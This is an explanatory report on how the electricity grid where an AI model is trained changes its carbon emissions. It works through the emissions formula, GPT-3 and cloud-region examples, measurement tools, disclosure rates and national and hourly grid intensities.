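# How the location of an AI training run changes its carbon emissions, and whether training should move to low-carbon grids

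## How the emissions of a training run are calculated

Training an AI model uses electricity, and generating that electricity usually releases carbon dioxide. Grids that burn a lot of coal emit many times more per unit of electricity than grids that run on hydropower or nuclear energy, so the emissions from the same computation depend heavily on where the computers are. Some researchers conclude that developers should train their models where the electricity is clean. Critics answer that a training run in a clean region mostly uses clean power that other customers would have used. Others would leave the computers where they are and have developers pay for new clean power plants. All three groups start from the same short calculation.

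A training run is the computation that sets a model's parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine how the model responds to an input. A program feeds data through the model, measures the error in its predictions, adjusts the parameters slightly and repeats. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. The chips turn the electricity they use into heat, so cooling them takes additional electricity.

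Training is only part of a model's electricity use. The chip maker NVIDIA estimated in 2019 that 80 to 90 percent of machine-learning work was inference, which means running finished models to answer requests. But a training run is easier to measure and to move than inference, because it happens once, over a known period, and no user is waiting for a reply.

### The formula

Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, reduce the calculation to two lines, which in the units used here are:

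energy (kWh) = number of chips × average power per chip (watts) × hours × PUE ÷ 1,000

operational emissions (kg) = energy (kWh) × carbon intensity (g/kWh) ÷ 1,000

Energy use depends on the number of chips multiplied by the hours they run, so ten thousand chips running for two weeks use as much energy as one thousand running for twenty weeks. The power figure should include each chip's share of the memory, fans, network equipment and host processor. Patterson and colleagues prefer a measurement to the manufacturer's rating because the measured power can be higher or lower than the rating. NVIDIA rates its V100 graphics processor at 300 watts, but it drew 330 watts in use, including its share of the server's power. Google's TPU v3 is rated at 450 watts but drew between 245 and 310.

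Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computers use. A PUE of 1.0 would mean that cooling and power conversion used no electricity. The average for US data centres was 1.59 in 2020, while Google's data centre in Iowa had a PUE of 1.11.

Carbon intensity is the emissions per unit of electricity, measured in grams of carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e) per kilowatt-hour (g/kWh). CO2e counts methane and other greenhouse gases as the mass of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect.

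The calculation covers only the hours entered into it, and published figures mostly leave out the many trial runs that developers make before the final one. Patterson and colleagues cite a search for efficient models in which the exploration took about as much computation as the final training.

### The case of GPT-3

GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, is small by present standards, but it is a good example to work through because OpenAI gave Patterson and colleagues nearly every input to the calculation.

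OpenAI published the run's total computation, 3.14 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, and told the researchers that each V100 chip performed 24.6 trillion operations a second on this job. Dividing the total by that speed gives about 3.5 million chip-hours. If OpenAI used 10,000 of the chips, as an NVIDIA press release suggested, the run lasted 14.8 days.

Ten thousand chips at 330 watts each draw 3.3 megawatts, which over 14.8 days comes to about 1,170 megawatt-hours (1 MWh is 1,000 kWh). OpenAI put the data centre's PUE at 1.10, which raises the total to 1,287 MWh. At the US average of 429 g/kWh, the emissions are 552 tonnes of CO2e. A full passenger jet emits about 180 tonnes flying from San Francisco to New York and back, so the run emitted roughly as much as three such trips.

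The least reliable input is the carbon intensity of 429 grams per kilowatt-hour, because Patterson and colleagues used the national average instead of a figure for the Microsoft data centre where the model was trained. The chip speed, wattage and PUE came from OpenAI, so the energy estimate behind the 552 tonnes is fairly solid, but location can change the result more than any other input.

The table gives the emissions of GPT-3's training computation at three grid carbon intensities, using both the PUE that OpenAI reported and the US average PUE. The lowest intensity, 20 g/kWh, is the value that *Quantifying the Carbon Emissions of Machine Learning* (Lacoste, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) lists for Quebec, which runs on hydropower. The highest, 700 g/kWh, is a reasonable figure for a grid that depends on coal, and the third is the US average.

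| Carbon intensity | PUE 1.10 | PUE 1.59 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 g/kWh | 26 t | 37 t |
| 429 g/kWh | 552 t | 798 t |
| 700 g/kWh | 901 t | 1,302 t |

Emissions increase 35-fold down a column and by 45 percent across a row. Emissions are proportional to the grid's carbon intensity, so a job of any size emits half as much on a grid with half the intensity.

Carbon intensity and PUE depend on the site, and the other factors depend on the job. The model's design and data determine how much computation the run needs, and the choice of chip determines how fast and at what wattage that computation runs. Moving the run doesn't change these job factors if the new site has the same chips. In tests by Patterson and colleagues, Google's TPU v2 did 5.6 to 6.2 times as much work per watt as the P100, an NVIDIA processor of the same period, so a move to a cleaner grid with less efficient chips could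 lose much of the reduction in emissions.

A training run's emissions depend on the local grid as well as on how much electricity the run uses, as two of Google's runs show. Google trained the language model T5 in Taiwan with 86 MWh and another, Switch Transformer, in the US state of Georgia with 179 MWh. The Switch Transformer run used more than twice as much electricity but caused only about one and a half times the emissions (72 tonnes against 47), because Georgia's grid was cleaner than Taiwan's.

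### What the carbon figure counts

The carbon intensity calculated for a grid depends on several choices about what to count, and much of the disagreement about whether to move training comes from those choices.

A grid's average carbon intensity is its total emissions over a period divided by its total electricity; the 429 g/kWh for the United States is an average. Marginal carbon intensity is the change in the whole power system's emissions when someone uses one more kilowatt-hour at a given place and time. The two can differ widely, for instance on a grid where hydropower supplies most of the electricity but a gas plant increases its output to meet extra demand.

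Direct emission factors count only the emissions from burning fuel at power plants, while life-cycle factors also include those from building the plants and supplying the fuel. Wind power therefore has a direct factor of zero, but CodeCarbon's *Methodology*, the manual for a popular measuring tool, gives it a life-cycle factor of 26 g/kWh.

Location-based accounting applies the local grid's carbon intensity to all the electricity a buyer uses, while market-based accounting credits the buyer for its clean-energy contracts and certificates. For Google's Iowa data centre in December 2020, Patterson and colleagues give 478 g/kWh before the company's wind contracts and 80 g/kWh after them. The lower figure uses a strict rule that credits only clean power on the same grid in the same hour. The same training run there, using as much electricity as GPT-3's, would count as 615 tonnes before the contracts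 and 103 tonnes after them.

**Operational and embodied emissions.** Operational emissions come from generating the electricity that the run uses, and every tonnage given so far is operational. Embodied emissions come from making the chips, servers and cooling equipment, and are spread over the equipment's working life. A cleaner grid at the data centre does not reduce them.

Most published estimates for AI training use average intensity and count only operational emissions. In *Measuring the Carbon Intensity of AI in Cloud Instances*, Dodge, Prewitt and colleagues (2022) used marginal intensity instead of average intensity to test pausing cloud jobs whenever it rose above a threshold, but they found that choosing the right region could cut operational emissions the most.

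### What the calculators do

Two free tools do the multiplication. One is ML CO2 Impact, a web page that Lacoste and colleagues built in 2019. The user enters the type of chip, the hours of use, the cloud provider and the region. The page looks up the chip's rated power, the region's carbon intensity and the share of emissions that the provider offsets, then returns the emissions in kilograms and a paragraph for use in a research paper.

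Bouza Heguerte, Bugeau and Lannelongue (2023), in *How to estimate carbon footprint when training deep learning models?*, compared seven tools for estimating training emissions and found that the calculator by Lacoste and colleagues ignores PUE and assumes the chip runs at full load throughout. Lacoste and colleagues also had to assume that every data centre draws on its local grid, since providers rarely publish the details. The carbon data are old. In the tool's code repository, *Machine Learning's CO2 Impact*, Lacoste, Luccioni and Schmidt describe it as "passively maintained", with no active updates. The original tables list Google's site at Council Bluffs at 566 g/kWh and Microsoft's at Des Moines at 737 g/kWh, though both are in Iowa.

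CodeCarbon works differently. It is a software package that runs alongside the training code, reads the power draw of the graphics chips, the main processor and the memory every 15 seconds, and adds up the energy. It leaves PUE at 1.0 unless the user sets another value. For carbon intensity it works down a list and stops at the first entry that yields a number:

1. a value that the user has supplied
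2. a table of cloud regions
3. live data from the service Electricity Maps, if the user has an access token
4. regional figures, for six countries
5. the national figure
6. a world average of 475 g/kWh

The output file does not record which step supplied the carbon intensity. Amazon and Microsoft publish no carbon intensity for their separate cloud regions, so jobs there often get their figure from a later step, and a job whose location the software cannot identify gets the world average. The calculated emissions from GPT-3's electricity would then be 611 tonnes whether the chips were in Quebec or in a coal region. CodeCarbon's national figures are also life-cycle values, while its figures for Chinese provinces count only carbon dioxide and leave out the life cycle, so comparing a province with a foreign country makes the province look cleaner than it should.

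Bouza Heguerte and colleagues ran a training job of about one minute on a machine with eight graphics chips. The seven tools estimated its energy use at between 2.6 and 38 watt-hours, with ML CO2 Impact giving the highest figure. Part of that spread arises because some tools count the whole machine and others only one program, and a one-minute job is a difficult test. The error is smaller on large runs. Patterson and colleagues compared ML CO2 Impact's estimates with their own location-based figures and found ratios between 0.53 and 1.64.

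An error in the energy estimate has little effect on the choice of site because it is the same for each site and cancels out, but an error in carbon intensity does not cancel. CodeCarbon's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the error in its fallback estimate of processor power as roughly −60 to +190 percent, and still describes carbon intensity as often the larger source of error. These errors are too small to hide a difference as wide as that between hydropower and coal, but they may hide a difference of a fifth between two neighbouring grids.

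### How often developers disclose the inputs

Outsiders can apply the formula only if developers publish its inputs, and estimates made without them can be badly wrong. In 2019 an outside team estimated that Google's automated search for a better model design had emitted 284 tonnes. Patterson and colleagues, some of whom had worked on that search, put the true figure at 3.2 tonnes. Two errors made the outside estimate 88 times too high. The team had not realised that the search used a small stand-in task, which accounted for a factor of about 19, and it had assumed average US conditions when Google's chips and data centres were more efficient.

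Wang, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Hugging Carbon*, counted disclosures on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open AI models. The site has had a standard field for training emissions since 2022. Of about 2.1 million repositories, 2,422 fill it in, which is under 0.2 percent. That number makes things look slightly worse than they are, because many repositories are copies or format conversions that involved no new training. Wang and colleagues therefore also examined 5,227 models with more than 5,000 downloads each, after removing duplicates:

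| Input | Share of popular models that disclose it |
| --- | --- |
| Type of graphics chip | 18.25% |
| Number of chips | 7.91% |
| Running time | 3.42% |
| Training region | 1.03% |
| Electricity use | 0.29% |
| Carbon intensity of the grid | 0.10% |

Location is among the least reported details. Only 54 of these models have a reported training region and five a reported carbon intensity, yet 292 have a usable emissions total, so in most cases a reader cannot tell which grid the total is based on. Some totals were impossible. One text-moderation model had a reported total of 0.04 grams, equivalent to about one second of work by a single chip, and Wang and colleagues discarded the figure.

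Where a developer gave no region, the study inferred one from the developer's computing facilities or institution, or used a world average of 445 g/kWh if that wasn't possible. For models with disclosed emissions, 74 percent of the estimates were within a factor of two of the disclosed figure. The estimate for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 8,176 tonnes, compared with 8,930 disclosed. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, it was 1,010 tonnes, compared with 1,900 disclosed. Estimates like these are useful for totals across thousands of models, but they are a poor guide to whether a particular run used a clean grid.

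Stanford's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) reports that ten of thirteen major companies published nothing about the energy use, carbon emissions or water use of building their flagship models: AI21 Labs, Alibaba, Amazon, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. Google researchers had urged in 2021 that papers on large models state the models' energy use and emissions. AI21 Labs did so for its model in 2024, reporting between 570 and 760 MWh, but *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) notes that it gave no such figures the following year.

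## How the carbon intensity of electricity differs between countries and grids

To estimate a training run's emissions from its region, a reader needs the carbon intensity of the local grid, which depends mostly on which power plants supply it. The figure also depends on who calculated it and for which year, and for the cleanest grids these differences can change it severalfold.

### Emissions by type of power plant

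Coal and gas plants emit carbon dioxide as they burn fuel. Dams, reactors, wind turbines and solar panels burn nothing, so their life-cycle emissions come mainly from building them and, for reactors, from mining and processing uranium. The table gives life-cycle emission factors in g/kWh from RTE, the French transmission grid operator, and the median factors published in 2014 by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body.

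| Type of plant | RTE | IPCC median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coal | 941 | 820 |
| Oil | 928 | – |
| Gas (combined cycle, the most efficient kind) | 389 | 490 |
| Biomass | – | 230 |
| Solar panels | 43 | 48 |
| Onshore wind | 16 | 11 |
| Nuclear | 7 | 12 |
| Hydropower | 6 | 24 |

In both lists, coal's emissions are roughly twice those of gas, and gas's are at least eight times those of solar. The lists differ most on hydropower. Reservoirs can release methane from rotting plants, and estimates of how much vary widely between dams.

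A grid's average carbon intensity is the sum of each plant type's share of the electricity multiplied by its emission factor. Great Britain is a good example because its grid is unusually mixed. The shares below are for 2025 and come from *Electricity Grid Review 2025*, a set of country reports by the data service Electricity Maps. The factors are the IPCC medians.

| Source | Share of generation | Factor (g/kWh) | Contribution (g/kWh) |
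| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gas | 32.3% | 490 | 158.3 |
| Biomass | 8.3% | 230 | 19.1 |
| Wind | 35.8% | 11 | 3.9 |
| Solar | 7.8% | 48 | 3.7 |
| Nuclear | 14.2% | 12 | 1.7 |
| Hydropower | 1.4% | 24 | 0.3 |
| Total | 99.8% | | 187 |

Gas supplied a third of the electricity and caused 85 percent of the emissions. If coal plants had supplied that third instead, the average carbon intensity would have been 294 grams per kilowatt-hour rather than 187. Electricity Maps uses its own emission factors and calculates an average of 196, about 5 percent higher than 187. Using RTE's lower factor for gas would reduce the average from 187 to 154.

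Even on very clean grids, a small share of fossil-fuelled generation can cause most of the emissions. RTE calculates that fossil-fuelled plants produced less than 4 percent of French electricity in 2025 but caused 63 percent of its life-cycle emissions.

### Averages for fifteen grids

The next table covers places that host a lot of computing or that developers often propose for it. The figures come from several sources, so differences in method alone could explain a gap of 10 or 20 percent between two rows.

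The Electricity Maps rows count life-cycle emissions and include imported electricity. The German row, from Electricity Maps' *Germany Electricity Grid*, covers January to November. The figures for China and India are from the energy think tank Ember, which counts life-cycle emissions from the electricity each country generates, according to Our World in Data's *Lifecycle carbon intensity of electricity generation*. The Chinese figure comes from a newspaper article, The Financial Express' *US coal binge helps Asia pull ahead of the West in clean power push* (2025), and the Indian one from a computer science paper, Zhang, Yan and colleagues' *Context Is Not Free* (2026). The figures for Singapore and the Gulf states are from *2025 Electricity Emission Factors* by ABB, an industrial equipment maker. ABB gives Norway only 5.5 g/kWh, which suggests that it counts little beyond the fuel burned,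 so the Singapore and Gulf figures would be somewhat higher on a life-cycle basis.

| Grid | g/kWh | Period | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quebec | 20 | 2011 factor set | Lacoste and colleagues |
| Sweden | 21 | 2025 | Electricity Maps |
| Iceland | 28 | published 2026 | blog ranking |
| Norway | 30 | 2025 | Electricity Maps |
| France | 32 | 2025 | Electricity Maps |
| Great Britain | 176 | 2025 | Electricity Maps |
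| Ireland | 301 | 2025 | Electricity Maps |
| Germany | 329 | Jan–Nov 2025 | Electricity Maps |
| United States | 350–370 | 2025 | calculated from the generation mix |
| Singapore | 378 | 2025 edition | ABB |
| Qatar | 461 | 2025 edition | ABB |
| China | 562 | Jan–Oct 2025 | The Financial Express |
| Saudi Arabia | 597 | 2025 edition | ABB |
| India | 705 | 2024 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Australia (Sydney) | 802 | 2011 factor set | Lacoste and colleagues |

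The US row is calculated the same way as the British example. In 2025 US plants generated 40 percent of their electricity from gas, 17 percent from nuclear energy and 16 percent from coal. The IPCC factors give an average of about 350, and RTE's higher factor for coal raises it to about 370. The true figure is probably higher still, since the IPCC factors give 485 for China, while Ember reports 562.

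The figures for Iceland, Quebec and Australia are the least reliable. Iceland's comes from a blog post, *Iceland tops the world rankings in clean electricity* (2026), though 28 is plausible for a country that runs on hydropower and geothermal heat. The Quebec and Sydney figures date from 2011 or earlier. Quebec's is probably still about right because the province still runs on hydropower. Australia has since built a lot of solar power, and Fulghum, Suarez and colleagues count it among the leaders in storing that power in batteries (*Global Electricity Review 2026*, Ember's annual report). Its average today is almost certainly well below 802.

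Zhang and colleagues compared Ember's 2024 averages for 21 countries and found a 20-fold range, from 35 grams per kilowatt-hour in Switzerland to 705 in India. The table above gives a 34-fold difference between Sweden and India. These ratios are sensitive to error because the smaller number is so uncertain. If Sweden's true figure were 35 instead of 21, the ratio would drop to 20, but the emissions avoided by using a megawatt-hour there instead of in India would fall only from 684 kg to 670 kg.

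### Differences inside a country

National averages hide large regional differences in big countries, so knowing only that a model was trained in the United States is little help in estimating its emissions. Google Maps Mania's *Mapping the Carbon Footprint of the Global Grid* (2026) quotes Electricity Maps' figure of 688 g/kWh for Missouri in August 2025, nearly twice the estimate for the whole United States. France was at 25 that month. The older regional figures that Lacoste and colleagues collected range from 241 in California to 568 in Ohio, with Oregon at 298, Virginia at 368 and Texas at 460. These numbers are out of date, but they show a more than twofold spread within one country.

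Canada has an even wider spread. Alberta generates most of its electricity from gas, which makes its grid more than ten times as carbon-intensive as Quebec's.

Norway and Sweden both have clean electricity, but carbon intensity also varies within them. Together they have nine bidding zones, areas with their own wholesale electricity price. In *Ett utslippstall dekker ni budområder i to land* (2026), an opinion piece on the engineering news site Tu.no, Eirik Botten Nicolaysen, founder of the Norwegian company EcoDeco, criticizes CodeCarbon for using a single value of 18.0 g/kWh for all nine. He calculated 2025 averages from each zone's generation and the IPCC's emission factors, and got values from 14.5 g/kWh in SE3, which has most of Sweden's nuclear power, to 39.7 g/kWh in NO4 in northern Norway. NO4 is the only zone with a noticeable share of gas, 3.6 percent in 2025.

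Nicolaysen has a stake in the matter, as he has proposed his own figures to CodeCarbon. Electricity Maps' data support most of his case:

- **National averages.** Norwegian plants averaged 28.7 g/kWh in 2025 and Swedish plants 19.0. A value of 18.0 is therefore about right for Sweden and more than a third too low for Norway.
- **The dirtiest zone.** Electricity on the link between NO4 and its southern neighbour averaged 47 g/kWh, against 25 to 28 on the other Norwegian links. This fits his result for NO4.
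- **The cleanest zone.** Electricity passing from SE3 to the far south of Sweden averaged 21 g/kWh, while electricity arriving in SE3 from the north averaged 15. This doesn't fit his claim that SE3 is the cleanest of the nine.

The mismatch over SE3 may come from a difference in method. Nicolaysen counts only what each zone generates, and he leaves out the share of SE3's generation with no recorded source, about 5 percent. He also reports that CodeCarbon's own factors would put all nine zones above 18.0, between 24.7 and 51.7.

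For a training run that uses 1,000 MWh, the difference in emissions between SE3 and NO4 is about 25 tonnes by his figures. That matters when choosing a site within Scandinavia, but the same run would emit about 700 tonnes in India.

### Differences within a day

Carbon intensity also changes from hour to hour, as the wind drops, the sun sets or demand rises. These are Electricity Maps' figures for 2025, in g/kWh. The last column gives the lowest and highest of 24 averages, one for each hour of the day, taken over the whole year.

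| Grid | Year's average | Cleanest hour | Dirtiest hour | Typical day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Norway | 30 | 24 | 53 | 29–33 |
| Sweden | 21 | 12 | 58 | 18–27 |
| France | 32 | 14 | 87 | 26–34 |
| Great Britain | 176 | 51 | 379 | 147–216 |
| Ireland | 301 | 105 | 574 | 282–329 |

Norway's carbon intensity is steady by any measure. In France and Sweden it varies a lot in relative terms but little in absolute terms. France's dirtiest hour was more than six times as carbon-intensive as its cleanest, but the difference was only 74 grams per kilowatt-hour, compared with 469 in Ireland. Germany's carbon intensity also varies widely, with daily averages ranging from 111 to 560 grams per kilowatt-hour between January and November.

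Great Britain's carbon intensity varies partly with the time of day. In spring 2025 its grid averaged 124 g/kWh at 13:00, when solar output was high, and 223 at 19:00. Ireland's extremes are further apart, but its carbon intensity varies much less over a typical day because wind, which blows at any hour, supplies 39 percent of its generation. According to the Central Statistics Office's *Electricity Supply by Source 2025*, the renewable share of Ireland's generation was lowest on 20 January, at 11 percent, and highest on 23 February, at 86 percent. In Electricity Maps data, Ireland's carbon intensity was highest and lowest on the same two dates.

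Swings this large can change which of two similar grids is cleaner. Zhang and colleagues followed Austria, Great Britain, Belgium and California at five-minute intervals in 2025, and each was the cleanest of the four between 13 and 32 percent of the time. At any given moment, the dirtiest of the four was typically a little over twice as carbon-intensive as the cleanest. When two grids have very different carbon intensities, the same one is always cleaner. Sweden's electricity in its dirtiest hour of 2025 was much less carbon-intensive than Ireland's in its cleanest.

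A training run that lasts for weeks averages out daily swings in carbon intensity, so its location matters more than its starting hour. The season still matters. Carbon intensity on a typical day in Ireland ranged from 333 to 381 g/kWh in spring 2025 and from 242 to 295 g/kWh in autumn, so an identical month-long run would have emitted roughly a quarter less in autumn.

### Why sources disagree: the case of France

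Anyone looking up France will find figures that differ by a factor of five:

| g/kWh | Where it appears | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 105 | Lacoste and colleagues' 2019 table | 2011 factor set |
| 57 | the published account of training BLOOM, an open language model, in France in 2022 | national average |
| 41 | a 2026 ranking in the trade magazine Energy Digital, *Top 10* (2026) | not stated |
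| 32.0 | Electricity Maps, 2025 | life cycle, after imports |
| 29.6 | Electricity Maps, 2025 | life cycle, French generation |
| 29.0 | RTE, 2025 | life cycle, French generation |
| 21.7 | RTE, 2024 | direct, French generation |
| 20.0 | RTE, 2025 | direct, after imports |
| 19.6 | RTE, 2025 | direct, French generation |

Data on direct emissions from RTE, the French grid operator, go back to 1950 and use the same emission factors throughout, so the figures for different years are comparable. French electricity emitted 400 to 500 g/kWh until the end of the 1970s. The reactors that France built in the 1980s brought this below 100 by 1990, and it stayed at around 75 until the late 2000s. As coal and oil plants closed, emissions fell to an average of 47 for 2010 to 2023.

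The 2011 factor set behind the figure of 105 must include more than direct emissions, because the direct figure at the time was only about 75. The International Energy Agency's *Real-time CO2 Emissions from Electricity Generation* describes separate adjustments for trade between countries, upstream emissions and losses in power lines, and adjustments like these probably account for the other 30 grams. If so, about two-thirds of the drop from 105 to 19.6 comes from changes in the French power system and a third from changes in method.

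The gap between 57 and 19.6 grams per kilowatt-hour for France is also mostly due to the difference in year. France had a crisis in electricity generation in 2022. Power-sector emissions that year were about 23 million tonnes, judging by RTE's statement that they fell by almost a third to 15.8 million in 2023. By 2025 they were down to 10.9 million. Counting life-cycle emissions instead of only those from burning fuel added 9.4 grams per kilowatt-hour in 2025, so even if the figure of 57 includes the life cycle, that would explain only about a quarter of the gap.

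For a given year, the remaining differences between figures come from how emissions are counted. Counting life-cycle rather than direct emissions raised the French figure for 2025 by almost half, from 19.6 to 29.0 grams per kilowatt-hour. When RTE and Electricity Maps count the same emissions, their figures agree to within 0.6 grams.

A country's carbon intensity can be calculated for the electricity it generates or the electricity it consumes. The consumption figure better describes a data centre's supply, which includes imports. Electricity Maps estimates it by flow-tracing, which follows electricity across borders and gives each imported kilowatt-hour the carbon intensity of the grid it came from. In France, which exports far more electricity than it imports, the consumption figure was only 2.4 grams per kilowatt-hour higher than the generation figure. In Great Britain it was lower, at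 176 rather than 196, because the country buys a lot of clean electricity from France and Norway. It was also lower in Ireland, at 301 rather than 321.

The choice of emission factors matters more in Norway than in France because dams supply 89 percent of Norwegian generation. Hydropower adds about 5 g/kWh to the national average with RTE's factor of 6 g/kWh, and about 21 with the IPCC's factor of 24. Published figures for Norway therefore range from ABB's 5.5 g/kWh to Electricity Maps' 30. Sources also disagree about grids that don't depend on hydropower. Energy Dashboard's *2025 Electricity Review* gives Great Britain 128 g/kWh for 2025, over a quarter below Electricity Maps' 176.

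No agreed standard settles these differences. *Carbon intensity of electricity* (Citterio, Golinucci and colleagues, 2026), a review of the published factors, describes a lack of consensus on method and fragmented evidence. The practical remedy is to take the figures for every region in a comparison from the same source and year. Comparing an Irish life-cycle figure with a French direct one, for example, would overstate the benefit of moving training from Ireland to France.

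### How quickly the figures go out of date

Many of the factors in the 2019 table by Lacoste and colleagues date from 2011, so the table was already old when they published it. The next table compares it with the recent figures above.

| Grid | 2019 table | Recent figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| India | 920 | 705 |
| China | 680 | 562 |
| United Kingdom | 623 | 176 (Great Britain) |
| Ireland | 617 | 301 |
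| Germany | 615 | 329 |
| France | 105 | 32 |
| Sweden | 47 | 21 |

Part of each drop may be an artefact of the 2019 table. If the table overstates the UK's direct emissions by as much as it does France's, the older UK figure would be about 445 rather than 623, and the fall since then would still be about 60 percent.

China's decline is easier to trust because both figures come from Ember, which reported nearly 670 g/kWh in 2019 and 562 in the first ten months of 2025. A grid's carbon intensity can also change substantially in a single year. Ireland stopped burning coal for electricity in June 2025, and its power-sector emissions fell by about 8.9 percent that year, according to the Climate Change Advisory Council's *Annual Review 2026* (2026). The carbon intensity of the electricity it consumed fell by more, from 352 to 301 g/kWh, partly because it imported more electricity.

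The decline isn't steady everywhere. Carbon intensity barely changed in Great Britain and Germany between 2024 and 2025. Fulghum and colleagues found that emissions from the world's power plants were almost unchanged in 2025, because increases elsewhere offset falls of 37 million tonnes in China and 42 million in India. The IEA forecasts a faster decline in the world average carbon intensity, from 435 g/kWh in 2025 to 360 in 2030. A data centre that opens in 2027 will run for many years, and its grid's carbon intensity may change a lot in that time.

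Such changes can reverse a choice of region. The 2019 table lists London at 623 g/kWh, Tokyo at 516 and Singapore at 419, so a developer using it to choose among the three would train in Singapore. More recent figures are about 448 for Japan, 378 for Singapore and 176 for Great Britain, which makes Great Britain the cleanest of the three by a wide margin.

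## The case for moving training to low-carbon grids

Moving a training run to a grid with a twentieth of the carbon intensity cuts its operational emissions by 95 percent and still produces the same model. The case for moving training is mostly this arithmetic, plus the claim that training is unusually easy to move.

Lacoste and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the choice of server location can change a training job's direct emissions 40-fold, because electricity from renewable sources can emit as little as 20 g of CO2e per kWh and electricity from fossil fuels alone about 820. Their tables show a wider gap, from 16 g/kWh in Zürich to 920 in Mumbai. For the models of the time, which took several chips a few weeks to train, they estimated that choosing a cleaner location would avoid several hundred kilograms of CO2e. They did not expect the whole field to cut its emissions 40-fold, since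 the servers in clean regions would fill up if most people chose them.

Patterson and colleagues found that emissions differed 5- to 10-fold between locations within one country and one company. They called the choice of data centre "likely the easiest path" for practitioners to cut emissions. In response to early drafts of the paper, some of their colleagues at Google moved the training of a large language model to a site with a smaller carbon footprint.

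That 5- to 10-fold figure depends on Google's clean-energy contracts. Patterson and colleagues report the carbon intensity of three of Google's US sites between December 2019 and December 2020. Without counting the contracts, it ranged from 201 g/kWh in North Carolina to 478 in Iowa, a 2.4-fold difference. With the contracts counted, it ranged from 80 in Iowa to 415 in Georgia, a 5.2-fold difference.

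The same thing happens in the paper's main worked example, which compares training a translation model on P100 chips in an average US data centre with training an improved version on TPU v2 chips in Iowa. Emissions fell 57-fold, which breaks down into factors of 1.4 for the more efficient building, 5.5 for the chips, 1.3 for the improved model and 5.4 for the electricity. But Iowa's grid was slightly more carbon-intensive than the US average, so without the wind contracts the electricity would have raised emissions by about 11 percent. This example is better evidence for buying clean power than for moving to a clean grid. The evidence for moving comes from comparisons that use the local grid's own figures.

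### Why training can run almost anywhere

Companies run search engines and chatbots on servers in many parts of the world to reduce latency, the delay between a request and its answer. Training doesn't need quick replies, so Patterson and colleagues conclude that a company can confine it to a few data centres with clean electricity. They report that Google was installing many of its new TPU v4 chips in windy Oklahoma for this reason. Moving computation to clean power also makes sense because, as they point out, sending data over optical fibre is cheaper and more efficient than sending electricity over long distances.

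The argument also covers newer training methods that closely resemble serving users. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, learn partly by generating huge numbers of trial answers that a program then checks. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) found that generating trial answers took 87 percent of the energy in the training stages specific to the larger reasoning model in Olmo 3, a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI. The chips do the same work as when they answer users' requests, but no user is waiting, so a distant site is no worse than a near one.

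Moving a training run also takes little of a researcher's time, because anyone who rents computers from a large cloud company chooses a region before starting a job. Making the training code more efficient can take weeks of engineering, and *Measuring the Carbon Intensity of AI in Cloud Instances* suggests that a developer consider whether moving the job to a cleaner region would be a better use of that time.

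There are exceptions, such as medical data that privacy rules tie to one place, but most training has no such tie.

### The same job in different regions

Dodge and colleagues trained 11 models and recorded how much electricity the graphics chips used in each five-minute interval. They calculated what each job would have emitted in 16 regions of Microsoft's Azure cloud, nine in North America, six in Europe and one in Australia. For each region they used marginal carbon intensities for 2020 from WattTime, an organisation that estimates how power-system emissions respond to extra demand. They did not rerun the jobs in each region, so the differences in emissions between regions come entirely from the grids.

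The cleanest region averaged 200 g/kWh and the dirtiest 755 g/kWh, 3.8 times as much. Training a small version of the language model BERT on eight chips for 36 hours would have emitted about 7 kg in the cleanest region and 26 kg in the dirtiest. Each region's emissions per kWh changed little from month to month, so a developer could pick a region once and keep using it.

The largest job trained a language model with 6.1 billion parameters on 256 NVIDIA A100 chips for eight days and used 13.8 MWh. This was about 13 percent of a full training run, which Dodge and colleagues estimate would take 60 days, use 103.5 MWh and emit between 21 and 78 tonnes, depending on the region. The 57-tonne difference is about what seven average US homes emit in a year from all their energy use.

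These tonnages are too low because they count only the graphics chips. In a test on one server, the graphics chip accounted for 74 percent of the combined power use of the processors and memory, and cooling adds more. The ratio between regions would stay the same if every site had the same overheads. It might be larger in a wider sample, since the 16 regions include none in Asia, but marginal carbon intensities differ less between grids than average ones do.

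*Green AI Carbon Optimizer* (Chen, Gao and Zou, 2026) compares more than 100 cloud regions from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, using average carbon intensities. Its reference job runs eight A100 chips for 100 hours at 400 watts each, using 320 kWh before cooling. The table shows some of the best and worst regions.

| Region | Provider | Grid (g/kWh) | PUE | Emissions (kg) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
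| Montréal | Google | 22 | 1.10 | 7.74 |
| Stockholm | Amazon | 40 | 1.10 | 14.08 |
| São Paulo | Google | 90 | 1.15 | 33.12 |
| Oregon | Google | 120 | 1.10 | 42.24 |
| Singapore | Amazon | 410 | 1.35 | 177.12 |
| Tokyo | Google | 510 | 1.13 | 184.42 |
| Tokyo | Amazon | 510 | 1.30 | 212.16 |
| Sydney | Amazon | 680 | 1.25 | 272.00 |

The job emits 35 times as much in Sydney as in Montréal, almost entirely because Sydney's grid is 31 times as carbon-intensive. The Sydney data centre's higher PUE accounts for the remaining factor of 1.14.

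PUE matters more when two grids are similar. Singapore's grid is 20 percent cleaner than Tokyo's in this dataset, but Amazon's Singapore site has such a high PUE that the job emits only 4 percent less there than at Google's Tokyo site. The two Tokyo sites share a grid, but the job's emissions differ by 15 percent between them.

Chen and colleagues also tested how the choice of metric affects the recommendation. Their score, which weights carbon intensity at 40 percent, the share of renewable power at 40 percent and PUE at 20 percent, ranks Montréal first. Ranking by renewable share alone puts Stockholm first, where the job emits 82 percent more than in Montréal. They conclude that renewable share is a poor guide by itself.

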